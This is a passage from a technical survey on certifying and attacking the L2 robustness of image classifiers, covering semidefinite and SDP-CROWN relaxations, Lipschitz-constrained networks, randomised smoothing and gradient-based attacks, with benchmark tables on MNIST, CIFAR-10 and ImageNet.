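Chiu and Zhang tested three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. One was trained normally, one adversarially, and one against a linear relaxation. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 correctly classified images each method certified. The stronger semidefinite version also uses an interval for every neuron's input, computed by linear programming. The last column gives the number of images for which a projected gradient attack found no adversarial example.

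| Training | Radius | Fast-Lip | Best linear relaxation | Branch and bound | Semidefinite | Semidefinite with intervals | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 348 | 728 | 797 | 866 | 911 | 916 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 27 | 232 | 424 | 534 | 696 | 732 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 0 | 37 | 124 | 187 | 381 | 485 |
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 30 | 209 | 672 | 757 | 762 | 774 |
| Adversarial | 1.3 | 2 | 25 | 399 | 559 | 569 | 614 |
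| Adversarial | 1.5 | 1 | 11 | 248 | 392 | 411 | 471 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.0 | 66 | 411 | 641 | 708 | 730 | 755 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.3 | 8 | 61 | 430 | 474 | 514 | 612 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.5 | 2 | 23 | 316 | 350 | 391 | 505 |

The semidefinite method with intervals left 5 images undecided on the ordinary network at radius 0.3, but 104 at radius 0.7. It took 38 to 218 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 8 to 20 for the best linear relaxation and about 0.01 for Fast-Lip. Branch and bound would have been exact given unlimited time, but it was limited to 300 seconds per image, so its column measures speed as much as the quality of its bounds.

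### SDP-CROWN and larger networks

The SDP-CROWN relaxation of Chiu and colleagues combines the joint bound with the speed of layer-by-layer methods. Suppose that the inputs t of a layer's neurons lie in a ball of radius ρ around some centre t̂, and that the verifier wants a linear upper bound with slopes s_i on the sum of c_i·max(0, t_i). It needs a constant at least as large as

Σ c_i max(0, t_i) − Σ s_i t_i

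everywhere in the ball. SDP-CROWN adds the term (λ/2)(ρ² − ‖t − t̂‖²), which is never negative in the ball, and maximises the result over all t. This splits into a separate problem with a simple formula for each neuron. The neurons are still linked, because they share the number λ, which the verifier chooses to make the bound as low as possible. A full semidefinite relaxation needs about n² variables for a layer of n neurons, whereas SDP-CROWN adds only one. For a ball centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that the resulting constant is the best possible for the given slopes.

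SDP-CROWN is faster but certified fewer images on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, tested on 200 images at radius 1. It certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds per image, while the semidefinite method with intervals certified 53% in about 18 minutes. The 53% figure is doubtful because a 2026 attack on apparently the same network and images succeeded on all but 50.5% of them. Some of the certificates may therefore be wrong, perhaps because of numerical error.

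SDP-CROWN also loses accuracy between layers. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is generally tilted, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, suppose two neurons receive x1 + 0.1x2 and x1 − 0.1x2, with x in the unit disc. Their inputs never differ by more than 0.2, but the enclosing ellipsoid allows a difference of 2. Such errors matter a great deal unless training has kept the weight matrices well conditioned.

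In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues published an improved version that keeps the tilted ellipsoid. Using the ellipsoid exactly would require a large semidefinite condition, so they replace that condition with a stricter one that involves only sums of matrix entries. These sums are quick to compute for convolutional layers, where most of the entries are zero. They also optimise the slopes freely instead of taking them from the older linear bounds.

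The table gives certified accuracy for seven convolutional networks. The first three have a small Lipschitz constant. "Linear bounds" refers to α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes of its neuron-by-neuron bounds. Average times per image are in brackets.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Radius | Linear bounds | SDP-CROWN (2025) | 2026 version | 2026 version with branch and bound | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
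| MNIST, small constant | 48,000 | 0.3 | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% (5 s) | 82.5% (7 s) | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, small constant | 17,000 | 0.094 | 0% | 49.5% | 52.5% (7 s) | 58% (11 s) | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small constant | 62,000 | 0.031 | 2.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% (8 s) | 70.5% (14 s) | 72.5% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 4,800 | 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 4,800 | 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
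| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 6,200 | 0.031 | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 6,200 | 0.125 | 0.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

Training affects the result more than size does. At the same radius, the network with 62,000 neurons leaves far fewer images undecided than an ordinarily trained network with a tenth as many neurons. The radii are also small. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, moving a single colour value by 8 of its 255 steps is a change of length 0.031.

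### Margin divided by a Lipschitz constant

The simplest certificate needs no relaxation. Suppose that g changes by at most K per unit of distance, so K is a Lipschitz constant of g. Since g starts at g(x0) and must rise to 0,

r\* ≥ |g(x0)| / K.

For a linear classifier, K is ‖w‖ and the bound is exact. In the tanh network, K is √5 and the certified radius is 1.1/√5 ≈ 0.492, slightly below r\* ≈ 0.521. In the two-neuron ReLU network max(0, x1 + 0.2) + 4·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 1, K is √17 and the certified radius is only 0.194, compared with r\* ≈ 0.776. K is large because of the second neuron, even though that neuron is off near x0.

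A local constant avoids part of this loss. Within distance 0.6 of x0 the second neuron stays off, so K is 1 there and the certified radius rises to 0.6. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) computes local constants for deep networks with a semidefinite program, using bounds on each neuron's input to limit its possible slopes.

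Computing the smallest valid K is NP-hard, because for the maximum cut network it equals √C. Verifiers therefore use upper bounds, most often the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review, proves that this product is an upper bound for any composition of functions, and corrects some constants in the literature. For example, the sigmoid function has a constant of 1/4, although some papers give 1. Using 1 still gives a valid upper bound, but adds an unnecessary factor of four for every sigmoid layer.

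The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be a very loose bound because the layers may not all stretch the same direction by their maximum amounts. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, the product of the constants is 1, but the two layers together multiply both coordinates by 0.1.

For the normally trained MNIST network in the last table, the product is about 1,130, and the certificate proves no images robust at radius 0.15. For the network with 62,000 neurons, the product is about 5, and the certificate proves 47.5% of images robust in about a second. Neuron-by-neuron linear bounds certify 2.5% of images on that network.

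### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of one

One can build a network in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, instead of estimating K after training. The whole network then also has a constant of at most 1, whatever weights training produces. Its vector of scores changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the difference between two scores changes by at most √2. A lead of 1 over the second-highest score therefore certifies a radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the certificate requires a single forward pass.

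For the certificate to be useful, the bound of 1 must also be close to the network's actual Lipschitz constant. Orthogonal weight matrices achieve this for linear layers because they preserve the length of every vector, so a composition of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. ReLU can still shorten vectors by setting negative values to zero, so designers often replace it with functions that preserve length, such as taking absolute values or sorting pairs of values.

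Limiting the Lipschitz constant makes it harder to fit the data. The experiments of Chiu and colleagues include pairs of networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 80.5% accuracy, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was 325. Training that kept this product near 1 gave 62% accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.5% with ordinary training and 87.5% with the constrained training.

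Orthogonal layers reduce this loss. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, achieved the best CIFAR-10 results at the time, with 79.6% accuracy and 67.1% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (about 0.14). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they reached 51.8% and 39.3%. They replaced the final linear layer with a small smooth network with one hidden layer, and applied their curvature certificate to that network alone. The layers before it cannot increase distances, so a radius certified at their output also holds for the image.

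These networks long remained small by current standards, mostly with 32 million parameters or fewer, because keeping large matrices orthogonal during training was slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a faster method. Each training step multiplies a weight matrix by a close approximation of a rotation, computed from the first few terms of a series. After every pass through the training data, the method resets the matrix to the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

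LipNeXt also avoids ordinary convolutions. A single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses its orthogonal matrices to mix channels.

With these changes, Hu and colleagues trained networks of one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. They improved the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at radius 1, and set records on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy kept rising with network size, whereas in earlier designs it had levelled off quickly.

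### Averaging over noise

The other leading approach is randomised smoothing. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks it with Lipschitz networks as the current state of the art for L2 certification. The method adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p > 1/2, this answer stays the same within a radius of

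σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

The formula does not depend on the network's architecture or size. However, one can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and certifying each image takes many runs of the network. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged classifier, so the original network may still have an adversarial example much closer to the image.

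## Searching for adversarial examples

If g(x) ≥ 0, then x is an adversarial example and r\* is at most ‖x − x0‖. Certificates give lower bounds on r\*, so a certificate and a successful attack together give an interval that contains it. Most attacks follow the gradient of g, and they can fail because the gradient only describes g near the current point.

### Projected gradient on the L2 ball

One step of projected gradient moves a distance α along the normalised gradient and then returns to the ball if it has left it:

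y = x_t + α·∇g(x_t)/‖∇g(x_t)‖

x_{t+1} = x0 + min(1, ε/‖y − x0‖)·(y − x0)

The normalisation makes the step length independent of how steep g is. The attack in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) includes a small constant that keeps the division stable when the gradient is close to zero. Attackers usually repeat the search from random points in the ball (restarts) and target several wrong classes in turn.

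The two-neuron ReLU network max(0, x1 + 0.2) + 4·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 1 shows why restarts help. It has r\* ≈ 0.776 at x0 = 0, so a ball of radius 0.79 contains an adversarial example. Only the first neuron is on at x0, so an attack that starts there moves right and ends at (0.79, 0), where g is −0.01. The outcome of a random restart depends on where it begins:

- About 7% of the disc has the second neuron on, and from there the attack succeeds.
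- In about 32% of the disc both neurons are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack cannot move.
- From the remaining 61% it ends at (0.79, 0) again.

Ten restarts succeed about half the time. If 98 inputs that the network ignores are added, the successful starting points make up less than 10⁻¹⁸ of the ball, and restarts almost never succeed unless the attacker samples only in the plane of the two weight vectors. More generally, a proposition in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that a search with any fixed number of independent samples will almost certainly miss adversarial examples if they are rare enough under the attacker's sampling distribution.

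### Finding and recognising stationary points

In general, projected gradient is guaranteed to find at most a stationary point. On a smooth network, one gradient computation can identify such a point, because the gradient there is either zero or points straight out of the ball. The number of steps is also moderate. Tian and So (2025) recall in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* that gradient steps without a constraint reach a gradient of length at most δ after a number of steps proportional to 1/δ².

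ReLU networks have no gradient on their neuron boundaries. The usual substitute for a zero gradient there is Clarke stationarity, which requires some weighted average of the gradients of the adjoining linear pieces to be zero. This condition is weak because a minimum can meet it, even though an attacker wants a maximum. For example, |x| meets it at its minimum, x = 0, where the slopes −1 and 1 average to zero.

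The subgradient method, which uses the gradient of any adjoining piece, approaches Clarke stationary points under mild assumptions, but there is no general bound on how many steps this takes. Tian and So cite a theorem that, for any number of steps T, there is a piecewise-linear function of two variables, with slope at most 6, on which none of the first T points is near an approximately stationary point. They also cite an exponential lower bound by Kornowski and Shamir for every method that uses only local information about the function.

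Recognising such points can also be hard. Tian and So proved that testing whether a given point is a local minimum of a piecewise-linear function is coNP-hard, and that testing approximate Clarke stationarity is NP-hard. Negating the function gives the same results for maxima.

Recognising a local maximum is hard even for one-hidden-layer networks without biases. The origin is a local maximum exactly when the output is never positive. The zonotope result for output weights of both signs shows that deciding this is coNP-complete.

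For polynomial networks, testing whether a point is an unconstrained local minimum takes polynomial time up to degree three and is coNP-hard for degree four or higher. A verifier can therefore efficiently recognise an unconstrained local maximum of a network with cubed activations, although finding the global maximum over the ball is NP-hard.

In *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, Ye (2026) asked whether stationarity testing is easier when the number of variables d is small. For functions written as a maximum of minima of linear functions, enumerating the pieces takes polynomial time for each fixed d, with an exponent proportional to d. But deciding that a point is not a local minimum is W[1]-hard in d, so the test is presumably not fixed-parameter tractable.

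Ye's reduction from the clique problem uses two variables for each of the k places in the clique, and the direction of each pair selects a graph vertex. The function is zero unless the selected vertices are distinct and all adjacent to one another, in which case it can be negative. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when the graph has no clique of size k. Ye also constructs a small convolutional network whose training loss is this function, but the variables are the network's weights, so that result concerns training rather than attacks. For one-hidden-layer networks as functions of their input, the corresponding hardness follows from Froese and colleagues' theorem on positivity.

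These results rarely affect an attacker directly. If no neuron boundary passes through the point, g is linear around it, and the gradient is enough to tell whether the point is stationary. If k boundaries pass through it, at most 2^k linear pieces meet there. Rounding errors also make a search unlikely to land exactly on a boundary. The practical difficulty is that g may be much lower at a stationary point than at the maximum, even if the attacker correctly recognises the point as stationary.

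### The trust-region attack

A fixed step length is awkward to choose, because short steps are slow and long ones overshoot. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, adjust the length during the search. Their attack first picks the wrong class whose boundary is nearest according to the linear formula |g(x0)|/ν. It then repeats the following steps until the network changes its answer:

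1. Approximate the change in g around the current point by a simple model m.
2. Find the step Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ s that increases the model most, where s is the current step limit, and take it.
3. Divide the actual change in g by the predicted change m(Δ). If the ratio is above 0.9, multiply s by a fixed factor greater than 1. If it is below 0.5, divide s by that factor. Otherwise keep s.

The first-order version uses a linear model, so each step is s times the normalised gradient. The second-order version adds the matrix of second derivatives to this model and approximately solves a trust-region problem at every step. For ReLU networks this matrix is zero wherever it exists, so the two versions are the same.

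Unlike the ball in the verification problem, the region of radius s is centred on the current point instead of x0, and its radius changes from step to step. The search can move farther than ε from x0, so the attack returns an upper bound on r\* and does not decide robustness at a chosen radius.

That bound can be loose if the last step is long. In the tanh network 2·tanh(x1) + tanh(x2) − 1.1, a first step of length 0.5 is predicted to raise g by 1.118 and raises it by 1.059. The ratio of actual to predicted increase is 0.95, so the step limit grows. If it grows to 0.75, the second step ends about 1.25 from x0, more than twice r\* ≈ 0.521. Setting an upper limit on s, or searching back along the last step, removes most of this excess.

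Yao and colleagues compared their first-order attack with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool repeatedly jumps to the boundary predicted by a linear approximation. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to change the network's answer, and usually needs several runs to find a good weight for the penalty. The table gives the L2 length of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's own L2 length. The trust-region columns are for a version of Yao and colleagues' attack with a fixed step limit s.

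| Network | Average: DeepFool | Average: Carlini–Wagner | Average: trust region | Worst image: DeepFool | Worst image: Carlini–Wagner | Worst image: trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 5.60 | 3.12 | 3.97 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 5.79 | 4.51 | 4.43 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
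| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack found slightly smaller perturbations on average. On ImageNet, the trust-region attack found smaller perturbations on average but larger ones on the hardest images. Each adversarial perturbation found is an upper bound on the smallest one for that image, so the AlexNet row also shows that the Carlini–Wagner average was at least 70% above the true average minimum.

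The trust-region attack's main advantage is speed. It was up to 37.5 times faster than Carlini–Wagner on VGG-16, and on ResNet-50 it took about 1 second per image instead of 27 seconds. The version with a fixed s needed manual tuning. Adjusting s during the search avoided this and gave almost the same average perturbation sizes, but the worst perturbations on ImageNet were larger, for example 3.8% instead of 1.2% on VGG-16.

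Second derivatives helped only a little. On an AlexNet-style network with a smooth activation function and 76.6% accuracy, three first-order steps reduced the accuracy to 12.5% and three second-order steps reduced it to 10.7%. After ten steps the figures were 0.46% and 0.44%. The second-order steps required much more computation.

### Random networks

For networks with random weights, one can prove that the search is easy. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

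f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_i h(w_i·x),

with d inputs and m neurons. Each a_i is +1 or −1 at random, and each w_i is a Gaussian vector of length about 1. The input x has length √d, and the sign of f(x) is the network's answer.

Suppose that h is smooth (more precisely, that h is not constant and that h and its derivative are Lipschitz). For a failure probability δ, the theorem requires

m ≥ C₁ log³(1/δ) and d ≥ C₂ log(m/δ)·log(1/δ).

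Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a single step of length at most C₄√log(1/δ) along the gradient, or against it if f(x) is positive, changes the sign of f. The constants depend only on h, so for a fixed δ the perturbation has bounded length, while the input has length √d, which is 28 when d = 784.

The result for ReLU is similar, but it requires a network wider than the input, with m ≥ C₁·d·log²d, and d/log d ≥ C₂·log⁴m·log(1/δ). In both cases the width must stay below an exponential function of the dimension. An earlier proof by Daniely and Schacham used many gradient steps and covered only ReLU networks with far fewer neurons than inputs.

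The proof compares the size of f(x), the length of its gradient, and its curvature. With high probability, |f(x)| is at most a constant, because f(x) is a sum of m random terms divided by √m. The gradient's length ν is also roughly constant. The curvature is only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. In any fixed direction u, each neuron contributes a curvature proportional to (w_i·u)², which is about 1/d, and the random signs keep the total at about 1/d. The maximum over all directions is larger, about 1/√d. The gradient therefore hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, and a step of constant length is enough to bring f to zero.

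A ReLU network has no finite curvature bound, so Bubeck and colleagues instead count the neurons that switch between active and inactive. A step of constant length switches only about a 1/√d fraction of the neurons, up to logarithmic factors, and this changes the gradient very little.

The experiments covered 100 networks, with 100 inputs each, for every combination of d and m. Once d and m both exceeded about 50, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for every input. The required step size stayed about the same as d and m grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers showed the same pattern, but they had to be larger before the sign changed for every input.

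Smooth random networks are also often easy to verify exactly. For a tanh network with 784 inputs and 784 neurons, ν is about 0.68 and the weight formula gives a curvature bound of about 0.11. The small-ball guarantee then covers radii up to about 3.1, whereas r\* is usually below 2. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses the same condition to choose perturbations for fast adversarial training.

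All of this is consistent with NP-hardness, which requires only that some networks be hard to verify. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem concerns typical weights and an input far from the origin, while the graph network has carefully chosen weights and its x0 is the origin. The theorem also only guarantees an adversarial example at a moderate distance, whereas the maximum cut reduction requires knowing r\* precisely enough to distinguish k − 1 cut edges from k.

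Trained networks also differ from random ones. Bubeck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial training made networks fairly resistant to single-step gradient attacks, but attacks with several steps still succeeded.

### How close attacks come to r\*

Measuring an attack's error requires knowing the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Marro and Lombardi computed this with an exact mixed-integer solver for about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using small networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They also ran seven attack methods on each image, including projected gradient, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and random noise, and kept the smallest perturbation found.

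The results are for L∞ distances, so they do not carry over directly to L2. With strong but slow settings, the pool overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the averages were 4.65% and 2.04%. The fast attacks took about 8 hours on one desktop computer, while the full experiment with the strong settings and the exact solver took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

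The error was also predictable. A linear fit from the attack's distance to the true distance explained over 99% of the variation on average, so a user could correct much of the overestimate, though without a guarantee. The averages exclude the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver did not prove its answer optimal. If these cases were also harder for the attacks, the average error over all cases is larger.

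There seems to be no comparable L2 study on networks of this size, but L2 certificates give indirect evidence. On nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, Chiu and colleagues' branch-and-bound verifier left at most 2% of images undecided, so the attack in their comparison can have missed adversarial examples for at most 2%.

Other studies can only compare attacks with each other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 implementations of L2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks. The best two, DDN and APGD, scored 92.9%, and the worst implementation scored 22.6%. Across the distances tested, nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size.

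Small choices in the code can matter more than the algorithm. On ImageNet, one L2 implementation of APGD scored 95.9%, while the original implementation scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two had different default objective functions.

No single attack was best in every case, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several, choosing attacks, restarts and target classes to get the smallest perturbations for a given number of passes. Its largest L2 combination uses 12,000 passes, of which 4,000 go to restarts and 4,700 to runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

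Scionis and colleagues compared their combination of attacks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used by the main public benchmark. On 13 networks not used to choose the combination, it found adversarial examples for at least as many images as AutoAttack did at the benchmark's L2 radius. The share of images for which it failed to find one was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. For one ImageNet network at radius 3, AutoAttack failed on 20.3% of images and the combination on 15.5%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 4.8% of images. The combination may also miss some, and comparing it with other attacks can't rule that out.

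### Adversarial examples that attacks miss

Attacks do worse when gradients are misleading. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that classifiers trained by reinforcement learning have smaller input gradients than ordinarily trained ones, and that their gradient directions change more from one attack step to the next. Steps in changing directions partly cancel, so a search with a fixed number of steps moves less far from its starting point. An attack's success rate can therefore fall even if r\* has not grown.

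Replacing an exact verifier with an attack can also change which networks a selection method keeps. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes a method that uses a verifier to measure how much trained controllers can disagree, and discards those likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. When gradient attacks replaced the verifier, they often underestimated the largest disagreement, and the method kept some unsuccessful controllers that it had discarded with exact verification.

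A network can even be trained so that attacks miss a known adversarial example. *SoundnessBench* (2024) does this for L∞ perturbations to test verifiers. It trains networks to have chosen adversarial examples while being robust to the perturbations that projected gradient descent finds. If a verifier declares such a network robust at an input with a planted adversarial example, the verifier must contain an error, one that the usual comparison with attacks would probably miss.
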